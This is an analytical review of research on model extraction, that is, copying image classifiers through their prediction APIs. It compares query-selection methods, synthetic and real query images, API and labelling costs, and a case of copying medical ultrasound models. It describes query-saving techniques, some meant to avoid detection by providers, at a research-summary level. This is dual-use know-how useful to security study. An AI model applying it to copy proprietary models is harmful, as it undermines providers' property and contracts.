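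Pal and colleagues report that 30,000 queries improve fidelity on the image tasks by an average of 4.7 times over a copier who sends random noise. Sending the whole pool of photographs, with no selection, gives a 4.8-fold improvement over noise. Most of the gain therefore comes from sending photographs, and choosing among them mainly reduces how many the copier has to send.

That reduction requires more computing time from the copier. Doubling the number of rounds from 10 to 20, with the same 10,000 queries, raised fidelity by about five points for clothing and one for digits, but by less than a tenth of a point for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

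*Marich*, a later method (Karmakar and Basu, 2023), narrows a pool of public images in three steps. It keeps the images for which the substitute's predictions are least certain, picks a varied selection of these, and then picks from that selection the images on which the target's and the substitute's predictions seem likely to differ most. The copier has to estimate this difference from earlier answers, since the target has not labelled the new images yet. Karmakar and Basu want to save queries both to reduce the cost and because a provider may detect a copier who sends too many.

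Using only hard labels, Marich's copies reached about 60% to 95% of their targets' accuracy with roughly 1,000 to 8,500 queries. Its CIFAR-10 copy reached 71.65% accuracy after 8,400 queries, about 78% of the target's 91.82%. This result is hard to compare with ActiveThief's, because the two papers used different networks and ActiveThief measured fidelity, which is how often the copy's predictions match the target's.

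Choosing queries more carefully does not seem to change which targets are easy to copy. Raj and Varma replaced random selection with the entropy and k-center strategies on their indoor-scene task, and the targets built on foundation models were still easier to match than the ResNets. The same was true at every query budget they tried, from 2,000 to 20,000.

### Comparing budgets and images

ActiveThief's experiments used one kind of query image, so they can't show whether a copier should seek more answers or better images. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues varied both. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10: a small SimpleNet with 91.76% accuracy, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch with 93.61%, and a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet with 97.14%. All three returned only hard labels.

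The researchers attacked each target in 180 ways, combining three substitute models (a SimpleNet and pre-trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), three image collections, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing the images.

The three collections represent copiers with different access to data. The original images are from CIFAR-10 itself. CINIC-10 covers the same ten classes but takes most of its pictures from ImageNet. The researchers made the third collection with Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "dog photo". "Bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, so they wrote prompts for more than 30 kinds of bird, from ostriches to nuthatches.

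The table gives the fidelity of ResNet-18 substitutes copying the pre-trained ResNet-34, with randomly chosen images.

| Images sent to the target | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CIFAR-10) | 82.68% | 88.94% | 95.44% |
| Same classes, other source (CINIC-10) | 73.41% | 84.06% | 91.76% |
| Synthetic (Stable Diffusion) | 67.10% | 72.14% | 74.00% |

The gain in fidelity from each extra query shrinks quickly. With original images, the 4,000 queries after the first 1,000 raised fidelity by 6.3 points, while the next 40,000 raised it by only 6.5, about a tenth as much per query.

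Better images can make up for having far fewer queries. A copier with 1,000 original images got a better copy than one with 45,000 synthetic images. CINIC-10 images came closer to the originals, but it took 20,000 of them to reach 89.12% fidelity, about the same as 5,000 original images. A provider therefore can't tell how much protection a limit of, say, 5,000 queries gives without knowing what images a copier could send.

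The top row is a best case that few copiers could achieve, because the copier draws its images from the same 50,000 used to train the targets. The CINIC-10 row may also somewhat overstate how well copying works, because the published collection contains the CIFAR-10 images as well as images from ImageNet, and the paper does not mention removing the CIFAR-10 ones.

### Why more synthetic images helped so little

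With synthetic images, more queries did not always raise fidelity. It fell from 72.14% after 5,000 queries to 70.63% after 10,000 and 69.16% after 20,000, then rose to 74.00% after 45,000. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the images were too simple. A substitute model can learn to sort uncluttered, centred pictures of dogs and trucks without learning to recognise a dog half hidden behind a fence.

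The target's answers also gave the copier little new information. On held-out synthetic images, the pre-trained target's prediction matched the class in the prompt 96.78% of the time. The copier already knew that an image generated from "dog photo" was meant to show a dog, so most queries only confirmed the intended class.

A copier who checks the copy on simple pictures also overestimates how good it is. The substitute trained on 45,000 synthetic images agreed with the target on 97.50% of held-out synthetic images, but on only 74.00% of real test images. A copier using CINIC-10 would have underestimated the fidelity, measuring 83.48% when the true figure was 91.76%. Only the copier with original images would have got an accurate estimate.

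Oliynyk and colleagues argue that their synthetic copies nevertheless perform about as well as those from methods that use millions of queries. This is true of some of those methods. One earlier method that had only hard labels reached 78.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries, and theirs was within a quarter of a percentage point of that after 10,000 carefully chosen queries. DisGUIDE, however, reached 87.93% after 8 million. It depends on having that many, and when *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* limited it to 5,000 queries, its accuracy was 12.57%, barely better than guessing.

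### Why the target's mistakes are hard to copy

Accurate targets are usually easier to copy. In the same experiments, with 45,000 original images, the ResNet-34 substitute's fidelity was within a third of a percentage point of each target's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits the fidelity a copier can achieve, which may explain why accurate targets are easier to copy.

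They explain this by counting separately the test images that the target gets right and those it gets wrong. If $a$ is the target's accuracy, $p$ the share of its correct labels that the substitute repeats, and $q$ the share of its wrong labels that the substitute repeats, then

$$\text{fidelity}=a\,p+(1-a)\,q .$$

For the pre-trained target and the ResNet-34 substitute, $p$ was 98.18% and $q$ was 51.40%. The fidelity was therefore 0.9714 × 0.9818 + 0.0286 × 0.5140, or 96.84%. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, $p$ was about the same but $q$ was only 21.13%. A substitute that repeats nearly all of the target's correct labels and few of its mistakes has a fidelity close to the target's accuracy.

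The target's correct labels are easier to learn than its mistakes because they follow a pattern that the substitute can work out from other pictures. If the target labels thousands of trucks correctly, the substitute learns what trucks look like and will recognise new ones. When the target mistakes one truck for a ship, the cause may be an accident of its training that the substitute cannot work out from any other picture.

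Querying the target with its original training images probably made its mistakes even harder to learn. A trained network usually classifies its own training images almost perfectly, so the copier's 45,000 labels would have contained few mistakes to imitate. This would also explain why the ResNet-34 substitute for SimpleNet was 96.29% accurate, more than four percentage points above SimpleNet itself.

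A substitute's fidelity can be higher than the target's accuracy if the substitute repeats enough of the target's mistakes. It was 0.19 points higher for the SimpleNet target, and an earlier attack in the paper's comparison reached 94.09% fidelity against a target with 93.70% accuracy. The target's accuracy is therefore not a strict limit on fidelity, although the paper describes it as one.

With synthetic images, the pattern reversed. The ResNet-18 substitute reached 78.78% fidelity to SimpleNet, the least accurate of the three targets, and 74.00% to the pre-trained ResNet-34, the most accurate. Oliynyk and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. A more accurate target seems easier to copy only when the copier has images good enough to learn the task from.

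### What active learning added

Oliynyk and colleagues also tested a version of ActiveThief's combined strategy that saved computing time by shortening the list of border photographs and searching only part of the pool in each round. The table gives the fidelity of ResNet-18 substitutes that were trained on synthetic images to copy the pre-trained target.

| Queries | Random images | Images chosen by active learning |
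|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67.10% | 68.18% |
| 5,000 | 72.14% | 69.99% |
| 10,000 | 70.63% | 75.61% |
| 20,000 | 69.16% | 73.62% |

A copy trained on 10,000 queries chosen by active learning was better than one trained on all 45,000 images without it. Gains at this budget were similar for the other two targets, at 3.3 and 5.2 points. Results were mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 queries, perhaps because the first batch was too small to train a substitute that could select useful images. Active learning doesn't help a copier who can send the whole pool, because it only selects which images to send.

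Active learning's gains of almost five points against the pre-trained target are partly due to the poor results with random images at 10,000 and 20,000 queries. Active learning's result also got worse when the budget doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, so a difference of a point or two is unreliable.

Choosing images carefully helped much less when they were real photographs. In the paper's reported results against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a selection method beat random choice by only 0.5 to 1.7 points, for both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 and at every query budget up to 20,000. A copier with 5,000 synthetic images would have gained far more by finding 5,000 suitable photographs than by selecting the synthetic images more carefully.

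The researchers also tried *adversarial augmentation*, which alters pictures to move them across a boundary between classes and queries the target with both versions. It was less dependable. At 10,000 queries, it raised fidelity by 2.8 points for one target, lowered it by 3.8 points for another and barely changed it for the third.

### Small pictures, ten classes and a head start

The high fidelity after 1,000 queries depends heavily on the ResNet substitutes' pre-training on ImageNet. The SimpleNet substitute, trained from scratch, did much worse against the same pre-trained target.

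| Images sent to the target | SimpleNet, 1,000 queries | SimpleNet, 5,000 queries | SimpleNet, 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (CIFAR-10) | 48.16% | 71.49% | 90.33% |
| Same classes, other source (CINIC-10) | 39.30% | 61.76% | 81.73% |
| Synthetic (Stable Diffusion) | 23.57% | 35.04% | 51.01% |

SimpleNet is also a weaker architecture, so pre-training may not account for the whole difference. The ResNet results are more realistic for everyday objects, since pre-trained networks are free. For pictures unlike anything in ImageNet, a pre-trained network may help less, and a copier would need more queries.

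The study also covers only one small task. CIFAR-10 pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten familiar classes, so even 1,000 queries provide about 100 examples of each class. For a classifier of 200 bird species, 1,000 queries would provide five examples of each. Google's ready-made detector has 10,000 or more labels, so even 45,000 queries would give a copier only four or five pictures per label.

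## Is copying a classifier cheaper than building one?

Building an image classifier requires collecting images, paying people to label them and paying for the computing time to train a network. Papers on model extraction commonly assume that a copier saves on all three, because the target API supplies the labels, the copier sends whatever images are easy to get, and a few well-chosen queries replace a full training set.

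*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) tested these assumptions and found that the savings often disappear. It argues that researchers exaggerate the threat of copying, since copiers face costs comparable to builders'. The paper's experiments support much of this argument, but its price calculations support less of it. At current API prices, a copier who already has suitable images can get them labelled for a small fraction of what a builder pays.

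### When copying pays

Shafran and colleagues count a copy as a success if it is as accurate as the target and costs less than building one. Suppose the builder needs $N$ images, and pays $\ell$ to label each one and $c$ to collect it. The copier sends $Q$ queries, and pays $p$ for each answer and $c'$ for each image. Copying is then worthwhile only if

$$Q\,(p + c') < N\,(\ell + c).$$

One worked example uses CIFAR-10 and assumes the pictures are free, because anyone can find photographs of cats and trucks on the web. Labelling all 60,000 pictures with Amazon's labelling service, at $0.04 each, would cost $2,400. To save money, the copier therefore has to spend less than that on the API's answers.

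DFME takes about 20 million queries, so it is cheaper than paying $2,400 for labelling only if each query costs less than $0.00012. A copier who needs just 3,000 queries could pay up to $0.80 for each. The paper's text says the $0.00012 figure assumes Google's labelling service, but $2,400 is Amazon's price. Google's was about $2,000, which would lower DFME's break-even point to $0.0001 per query.

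A bigger problem with the 3,000-query case is that the copy would presumably be too inaccurate to meet the requirement to match the target. The case assumes the copier has 5% of the collection, and in the paper's own experiments even a copy trained on 10% of the training images was only 79.21% accurate, compared with 95.54% for the target. Comparing the cost of this copy with the cost of labelling the whole collection therefore makes copying look like better value than it is.

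### What answers cost now

Shafran and colleagues calculate the price at which a copier would break even but don't compare it with any API's prices. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* listed label detection at $1.00 per 1,000 images for the first million images a month, $0.80 for the next four million and $0.60 for the next 30 million. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision 价格*, in September 2025 Google gave customers 1,000 images a month free, then charged $1.50 per 1,000 up to five million and $1.00 per 1,000 after that. Oracle charged less than either, at $0.25 per 1,000 in March 2025.

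The table gives the resulting bills if the copier sends everything in one month, leaving out introductory offers for new customers.

| Queries | Break-even price per answer | Amazon | Google | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $0.80 | $3 | $3 | $0.75 |
| 45,000 | $0.053 | $45 | $66 | $11 |
| 100,000 | $0.024 | $100 | $149 | $25 |
| 20 million | $0.00012 | $13,200 | $22,500 | $5,000 |

*Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* recorded a flat rate of $1.50 per 1,000 answers for Google in 2019. At that rate, 45,000 answers would cost $67.50 and 20 million would cost $30,000. Google's volume discount cuts the larger bill by a quarter and barely changes the smaller one.

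Shafran and colleagues are therefore right about DFME. Even at Oracle's price, its 20 million queries cost twice as much as labelling CIFAR-10 by hand, and at Amazon's they cost more than five times as much. But most published extraction experiments use fewer than 50,000 queries, so their API bills are tiny. Someone copying a classifier could send about 1.6 million pictures to Google in a month, or 2.75 million to Amazon, before spending the $2,400 that hand labelling would cost.

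These prices are for general label detection. A company that sells access to a specialised classifier can charge whatever its customers will pay. Customers who want to copy a classifier they trained on Amazon's service pay by the hour instead. In one of AWS's pricing examples, a custom classifier processes 440,000 images in 44 hours at $4 an hour, or $0.0004 per image. At that rate, 20 million answers would cost $8,000, so DFME would still be too expensive.

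### What the builder pays for labels and images

Google no longer offers the labelling price in the paper. Google Cloud shut down its two paid labelling services, in October 2024 and January 2025, and now refers customers to its partners.

Amazon still sells labelling by crowd workers. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists the amounts a customer can offer a worker for classifying one image, from $0.012 to $1.20. Amazon also charges its own fee for each image, and AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* recommends having several people label each one. At the lowest rate, three workers per image would cost $2,160 for 60,000 images, before the fee. The paper's $2,400 is therefore still a reasonable estimate for images as easy to classify as CIFAR-10's.

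Copying can be cheaper when the pictures are difficult to label. Paying one worker the top rate for each of 60,000 images would cost $72,000, or $1.20 per image. Amazon's bill for 20 million queries would come to 22 cents per image, so even DFME's answers are cheaper than labels that cost more than that. The copier might still get a poor classifier, since DFME did badly on CIFAR-100 and tasks with costly labels tend to be even harder.

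The price of the images matters in the same way. Suppose each image costs $1. A builder then pays $1.04 for a labelled image, while a copier who sends the same kind of image to Amazon's API pays $1.001, a saving of less than 4%. The saving therefore depends largely on whether cheaper images will work. A copier who generates the images avoids the cost of buying them. With labels at 4 cents, DFME's 20 million queries would cost less than building if each of the builder's 60,000 images cost more than 18 cents to collect.

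Private images also limit the builder's choice of labellers. AWS requires customers who use its crowd workers to confirm that their images contain no personal information. A company with photographs of identifiable people has to use its own staff or hire a specialist firm, which may charge more.

### What the copier pays for computing

The cost model leaves out training, although Shafran and colleagues list it as one of the three main costs of a classifier. This doesn't affect the comparison if the builder and the copier each train one network of the same size on the same number of images, since their training costs are about the same, but it does if the copier trains several networks or uses a method that needs far more images.

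A single training job is cheap. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing*, as of September 2026, lists a machine with one A100, a powerful graphics processor, at $4.43 an hour, or about $106 a day. A small machine with the older T4 processor costs about $0.62 an hour. Amazon charges $1 an hour to train a custom classifier and reports that 90% of these classifiers take less than 24 hours, so most cost under $24.

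These amounts are small compared with $2,400 for labels but large compared with $45 for answers. A copier who uses active learning to reduce queries may train ten substitutes in turn. If each took two hours on the A100 machine, the computing would cost about $89, or twice the price of 45,000 answers. Removing 10,000 queries from an Amazon bill saves only $10, so active learning can cost more than it saves. A copier would need another reason to use it, such as a strict limit on queries or a fear of being noticed.

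### Is the target just a source of labels?

Shafran and colleagues wanted to find out what a copier gains from the target, so they first gave the copier a random sample of the target's training images. An ordinary copier doesn't have these, so the experiment shows what happens with the best possible images.

| Share of the training images | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| 10% (5,000 images) | 79.21% |
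| 50% (25,000 images) | 92.09% |
| Target, trained on all 50,000 | 95.54% |

With half of the training images, the substitute came within 3.5 points of the target. Oliynyk and colleagues got higher accuracy from 5,000 queries than Shafran and colleagues did with 10% of the images, but they used a substitute pre-trained on ImageNet. Shafran and colleagues used DFME's training settings, in which the substitute starts untrained. However, someone building a classifier can start from the same free pre-trained network and would then also need fewer labelled images.

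The researchers next kept the images the same and changed the labels. They trained one model on the target's full scores, one on its hard labels and one on the true labels that came with CIFAR-10. All three reached nearly the same accuracy, whatever share of the images they used. With 30% of the images, they also learned at about the same speed, so using the target's answers didn't shorten training. Scores gave a small advantage with 5% of the images, but it disappeared as the number of images increased.

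Shafran and colleagues conclude that for a copier with suitable images, the target is merely a *labelling oracle*, a source of labels for images the copier already has. The copy learns to recognise trucks from pictures labelled "truck", whether the label came from the target or a person. The result is plausible for this task because the target correctly classifies 95.54% of test images, and almost certainly an even higher share of its own training images, so its answers are nearly identical to the true labels.

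If extraction is only a way of getting labels, it is less impressive as a technique, but its financial case is simple to assess by comparing the API with other suppliers of labels. Shafran and colleagues write that the API isn't necessarily the cheapest and that crowd workers may be a good alternative for standard test collections. Current prices don't support this for CIFAR-10, where 50,000 labels cost $50 from Amazon's API and $2,000 from its crowd workers at the paper's rate of $0.04 per label.

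A fair comparison would give the builder and the copier the same images. With 5,000 images, the builder would pay $200 for labels and the copier $5, and their classifiers would be about equally accurate. The copier would pay a fortieth of the price but save only $195. With all 50,000 images, the saving would be $1,950.

The builder may also get labels for almost nothing. Shafran and colleagues treat CIFAR-10's pictures as free because anyone can gather them from the web one category at a time. Someone who finds pictures by searching for "truck" already has a rough label for each one. Some labels will be wrong, but correcting those costs less than labelling every picture from scratch.

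### Can unrelated pictures replace suitable ones?

The labelling oracle argument applies only to copiers who have suitable images, but much of the appeal of extraction is that a copier might not need them. Shafran and colleagues tested this by giving the copier a small share of the training images and filling the rest of a 50,000-query budget with random noise, photographs of house numbers or pictures from CIFAR-100.

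Extra queries with unrelated pictures help mainly when the copier has few suitable ones. With only 1% of the training images, or 500 pictures, the extra queries improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50%. With half of the training images, they improved it by at most 1.4%.

The form of the answer matters much more for these pictures.

| Images sent to the target | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, full scores |
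|---|---|---|
| 500 training images, rest noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 500 training images, rest house numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 5,000 training images, rest noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

In the first two rows, the target is more than a source of correct labels. A patch of noise has no true label, so a crowd worker can't say whether it is a truck or a frog. Only the target's answer gives the copier information about how the target works.

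Shafran and colleagues argue that this works only because the target's behaviour on irrelevant pictures happens to reveal its behaviour on relevant ones. In their example, the target separates two classes with a straight line, and only the middle section of the line matters for the task. A copier can work out the whole line from two answers, even if both come from far outside the middle. If the line instead bends several times outside the middle, answers from there reveal nothing about the middle, and a copier who doesn't know which section matters has to map the whole line. In their most complicated version, this takes at least ten answers.

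They then built a target that behaves like the bent line. For each picture, it follows these steps:

1. The original classifier computes its scores, softened with a temperature of 2 so that they are less extreme.
2. If the top score is above a chosen threshold, the target returns the original classifier's real answer.
3. If the top score is below the threshold, the target returns a made-up answer. Similar pictures get the same false class, and the false scores follow the same statistical pattern as real ones, so the copier can't easily tell them apart.

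This control removed most of the benefit of unrelated pictures. Copiers with few training images lost the most accuracy, falling to about the level they would have reached without the extra queries, or lower. Even 20 million DFME queries did not prevent the drop. The copies had used part of their training to learn the target's made-up classes.

The experiment is good evidence about why unrelated pictures work, but it doesn't show that they fail against ordinary services. A standard classifier gives its real answer to every picture, and both Orekondy and colleagues and Atli and colleagues made useful copies of such classifiers with photographs mostly unrelated to the task. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a copier can't save on both images and queries, but only when answers to unrelated pictures reveal little about the task, which depends on the target and the pictures.

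The researchers estimate that a random picture has a 0.00001% chance of being relevant to CIFAR-10, which they define as the target classifying it with more than 90% confidence. This estimate is particularly sensitive to the choice of scores. It uses the softened scores, and the same calculation with the original scores gives 59%. The classifier evidently assigns high confidence to a lot of noise, so its confidence is a poor guide to which pictures are relevant.

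Shafran and colleagues' comparison with active learning is more convincing. If a few thousand well-chosen queries could replace a training set, active learning should already have made large training sets unnecessary. The best methods they cite improve results on CIFAR-10 by only up to 7% when the learner can label 5% of the images, and by up to 5% when it can label 10%. They therefore suspect that impressive extraction results come mostly from the images the copier started with. Later experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues fit this explanation, since carefully selecting real photographs improved their results by less than two points.

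### Cheaper ways to copy

Shafran and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as medical imaging, where the API may be the cheapest source of labels. Another reply to their argument is that extraction has become more efficient since DFME. In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) agree that earlier work exaggerated the savings, but they present a method, E3, that makes copying much cheaper.

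E3 sends the target photographs from ImageNet, favouring those whose subjects resemble the target's classes. It uses a public language model to compare the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories with the names of those classes. If the target recognises trucks, for example, E3 picks more photographs from categories with similar names. The copier selects all the photographs before sending any queries and doesn't have to train a series of substitute models to choose them.

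E3 also gets more out of an overconfident target's scores. A provider could soften them with a temperature $T$, but Zhu and colleagues show that the copier can do this without the provider's help:

$$p_k^{(T)}=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the API returned for class $k$. The results are exactly the scores that the target would have returned at that temperature. The copier then softens the substitute's scores in the same way and trains it to match. The calculation needs the small probabilities, so it would not work with an API that returns only the top label or rounds them down to zero.

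To save computing time, E3 trains the substitute first on crops of 24 by 24 pixels and switches to the full 32 by 32 pixels near the end. This cut the running time on CIFAR-10 by about 13% and added no queries, because E3 sends the target only the original pictures. A final step adjusts the trained substitute to the pictures it receives in use, but this raised its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by less than a tenth of a point.

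Zhu and colleagues compared E3 with five other methods on a CIFAR-10 target that was 94.97% accurate. DFME and IDEAL generate their images, Marich selects real photographs, and CloudLeak and SPSG send slightly altered photographs. The table adds what the queries would cost at Amazon's current prices.

| Method | Queries | Cost of queries | Accuracy of the copy | Running time compared with E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
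| DFME | 20 million | $13,200 | 40.61% | 5.0 times |
| IDEAL | 250,000 | $250 | 65.22% | 10.2 times |
| CloudLeak | 500,000 | $500 | 87.65% | 4.7 times |
| SPSG | 5 million | $4,200 | 88.07% | 4.8 times |
| Marich | 100,000 | $100 | 90.66% | 2.4 times |
| E3 | 100,000 | $100 | 94.37% | 1 |

E3 produced a copy within a point of the target's accuracy for $100, compared with $2,400 to label CIFAR-10 by hand. Marich and CloudLeak also cost far less than labelling, but their copies were several points less accurate than the target. So by 2024, a copier could meet Shafran and colleagues' condition on this task without any of the target's images.

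The comparison with DFME exaggerates E3's lead. Zhu and colleagues got 40.61% from DFME, whereas Truong and colleagues reported 88.1% after the same number of queries on a similar target. Against Truong and colleagues' figure, E3's lead falls from more than 50 percentage points to about six. E3 still uses only one two-hundredth as many queries as DFME.

Zhu and colleagues call E3's setting data-free because the copier has no images from the target's collection. But the queries are real photographs from ImageNet, which has many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so E3 doesn't show that any pictures would work. This similarity may also explain why choosing categories by name improved the copy by only 0.37 points over random ImageNet photographs.

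The results were weaker on CIFAR-100. After 100,000 queries, E3's copy was 72.31% accurate, compared with 77.33% for the target. For a larger target with 81.88% accuracy, the copy reached 72.34%. A provider's real classifier might have more classes or handle pictures unlike anything in ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues left larger datasets and commercial APIs for future work.

### What the price comparison leaves out

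On CIFAR-10, E3 would save a copier at most about $2,300 in labeling costs. Extra work could easily cancel that saving, since 46 hours at $50 an hour would cost as much. Zhu and colleagues observe that implementing a sophisticated extraction method often takes more expertise than training a classifier from scratch. The copier may also need several attempts to find settings that work, each with new queries.

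Copying also carries a legal risk that building usually doesn't. A provider might close the copier's account or sue for breach of contract. Even a small chance of a lawsuit could outweigh a saving of $2,300, although someone who expects to avoid detection might accept the risk for a larger saving.

Many customers can keep paying for the API instead of copying or building a classifier. For them, making and running a copy has to cost less than the future API fees. Google Cloud charges $1.375 an hour to keep a custom image classifier available, or about $1,000 a month. The same money would buy a million labels a month from Amazon. A customer who already owns suitable computers, or who sorts pictures only once a week, could run a copy for much less, but may not be paying much in API fees either.

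Price matters less to someone who wants to attack or audit the target. Shafran and colleagues measured only how accurate the copies were, and true labels can replace the target's answers only when accuracy is the goal. Crowd workers can't tell an attacker how the target reacts to small changes in a picture, or tell an auditor which mistakes it makes.

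## What happens when all three limits apply, as in medical imaging?

Patients' scans are confidential, labelling them takes a specialist, and a company that sells a diagnostic classifier normally releases only its answers. In *Surpassing the Human Accuracy*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe assembling 1,255 gallbladder ultrasound images from 218 patients at a hospital in Chandigarh, India. They needed an ethics committee's approval and the patients' written consent, removed identifying details, and relied on biopsies to confirm the labels. Crowd workers paid 4 cents per label could not do this work. A copy of a medical classifier is therefore more valuable than a copy of a dog-breed classifier, but it is also harder to make, because the copier has few suitable images to send.

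In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tested how well a copier could do under these conditions. Their copier could send 5,000 images, received only hard labels and had none of the target's training images. It did have unlabelled ultrasound images from research collections, which it used through a new method called QueryWise.

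The researchers copied two research models, not a commercial service. *RadFormer* (Basu, 2022) describes the first, which classifies gallbladder images as normal, benign or malignant. To copy it, the researchers used 15,800 frames from 64 ultrasound videos as proxy data. The second model was a ResNet-18 that classifies lung images as COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or healthy. For this one, they used 13,032 lung images as proxy data.

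A conference reviewer objected that 5,000 queries is not a small budget in medicine, where many collections have fewer images. Raj and colleagues replied that other methods need millions of queries and that unlabelled scans are easier to get than labelled ones. Methods that generate their images do need millions of queries, but Pal and colleagues had already copied classifiers with 10,000 to 30,000.

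### Learning from images the target never labelled

Most methods train the substitute only on the images that the target has labelled. QueryWise also uses the images left over, in two stages.

In the first stage, the copier sends 5,000 frames, chosen at random or with the k-center strategy, and sets aside 500 of the answers for checking. The copier uses the other 4,500 to train an ordinary substitute, called the *anchor model*, which then stays fixed.

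In the second stage, the copier trains a new network, the *student*, which will become the final substitute. Each training batch mixes 16 answered frames with 112 unanswered ones. For an answered frame, the student's loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y,\hat f)+\alpha\,D(a,\hat f),$$

and for an unanswered frame it is

$$(1-\beta)\,D(t,\hat f)+\beta\,D(a,\hat f).$$

Here $y$ is the target's hard label, and $\hat f$, $a$ and $t$ are the scores of the student, the anchor and a third network, the *teacher*. $H$ is the cross-entropy, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between softened scores. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.5$, the loss gives somewhat more weight to the target's label than to the anchor's scores, and weights the anchor and teacher equally when there is no label. A frame without a label is used only if the anchor gives one class a probability above 95%.

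The teacher starts as a duplicate of the anchor and slowly follows the student. After each batch, its weights change by

$$\theta_t \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_t+0.001\,\theta_s ,$$

where $\theta_t$ and $\theta_s$ are the weights of the teacher and the student. A single odd batch therefore barely affects the teacher. After 1,000 batches, the anchor's original weights still make up about 37% of it.

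None of this gives the copier new information about the target, since all three networks depend on the same 4,500 answers. But the student trains on many more ultrasound images, and it learns from scores, whereas the target supplied only labels. Raj and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, removing the anchor hurt the copy considerably, more than removing the teacher did, but they did not report the same test on medical images.

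### The gallbladder copies

The table shows the main results. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that a classifier labels malignant, and *specificity* is the share of images without cancer that it does not label malignant. DeiT is a vision transformer.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90.16% | 92.86% | 90.00% | – |
| ResNet-50 copy, random frames | 66.39% | 61.90% | 85.00% | 71.31% |
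| The same with QueryWise | 71.31% | 81% | 80% | 74.59% |
| ResNet-50 copy, k-center frames | 71.31% | 71.43% | 87.50% | 68.85% |
| The same with QueryWise | 72.95% | 81% | 79% | 80.33% |
| DeiT copy, random frames | 71.31% | 78.57% | 81.25% | 74.59% |
| The same with QueryWise | 77.05% | 90% | 76% | 77.05% |
| Radiologist A | 70.00% | 70.70% | 87.30% | – |
| Radiologist B | 68.30% | 73.20% | 81.10% | – |

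The test set has only 122 images, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The target classified 110 images correctly, and the best copy classified 94. QueryWise improved accuracy in all five comparisons, including two with other architectures, but by only one to seven images. It probably does improve accuracy, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Even the most faithful copy disagreed with the target on one image in five, which would make it a poor tool for an audit.

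### Does the copy outperform radiologists?

Raj and colleagues' comparison of their copy with the radiologists is much weaker than it sounds. They write that the copy is more accurate, at 77% against the radiologists' 70%, and call this a sign of how serious the threat is.

Accuracy here means choosing correctly among normal, benign and malignant. Whether there is cancer is more urgent for a patient, and Basu and colleagues report that the radiologists judged this correctly for 81.6% and 78.4% of the images. The best copy's sensitivity and specificity imply about 99 correct answers out of 122, or 81%. The copy therefore roughly ties with the better radiologist at telling whether a patient has cancer, and its seven-point lead in accuracy comes from telling normal gallbladders from benign ones.

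The copy also makes different mistakes from the two radiologists. It missed fewer cancers, finding about 38 of the 42, whereas they found 29 and 30. But it raised more false alarms, on about 19 of the 80 other images (a specificity of 76%), compared with about 10 for one radiologist and 15 for the other. The radiologists' percentages fit 120 images with 41 cancers better than the full test set, so their scores may omit two images.

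Finding more cancers could be worth those false alarms, because patients whose ultrasound raises no suspicion usually get no further tests, but that depends on how common cancer is. A third of the test images show cancer, a far higher share than a general clinic would see. If 10 in 1,000 patients had cancer, the copy would find 9 of them and wrongly flag about 238 other patients, while Radiologist A would find 7 and wrongly flag about 126.

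Chance could also explain much of the lead. Seven points amounts to about nine images, and the test set covers only about 21 people, assuming the collection's average of nearly six images per patient. The 77.05% is also the best result among the paper's 11 copies, and a copier without the test set would not know which one to pick.

The radiologists saw single images and knew nothing else about the patient. *FocusMAE*, a later project on the same disease, is based on the observation that individual ultrasound frames may not contain enough information to show it. In practice, a radiologist can watch the moving scan and read the patient's history. The experiment shows that the copy does about as well as two specialists on one restricted task, which is still notable for a classifier trained on a few thousand hard labels.

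### How close were the proxy images?

The proxy videos were about as good as a copier could hope for. Basu, Singla and colleagues (2022) recorded them for *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning of Image Representations from Ultrasound Videos*, working at a Chandigarh hospital with a Logiq S8 ultrasound machine. *Gallbladder Cancer Ultrasound (GBCU) Dataset* (2022), the web page for the target's training images, lists the same hospital and machine. The patients are different, so no training image leaked to the copier. But on the scale of four levels of data access, these frames are almost original data, and someone copying a vendor's classifier would seldom know which hospital or machine to imitate.

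The frames vary less than their number suggests, because the videos run at 29 frames a second and neighbouring frames are nearly alike. The 5,000 queries average about 78 per video.

The videos are also less public than the paper implies. Under the *Gallbladder Ultrasound Video Dataset License Agreement for Usage*, nobody may use them commercially or pass them on without written approval, and uploading them to a vendor's API could arguably count as passing them on. A rival company in the experiment's scenario would therefore need permission to use the videos. Academics don't need to copy the target model, because its developers have released it and share its training images with researchers on request.

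### The COVID-19 copy

The two lung collections also share sources. *POCOVID-Net (2020)*, which introduced the target's training collection, lists clips from the websites of Butterfly Network, GrepMed and the POCUS Atlas. *COVIDx-US (2021)*, the source of the proxy images, also draws on Butterfly and the POCUS Atlas, so some clips could be in both collections. Raj and colleagues used only part of the proxy collection but do not explain how they chose it.

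Despite this possible advantage, the copies were poor.

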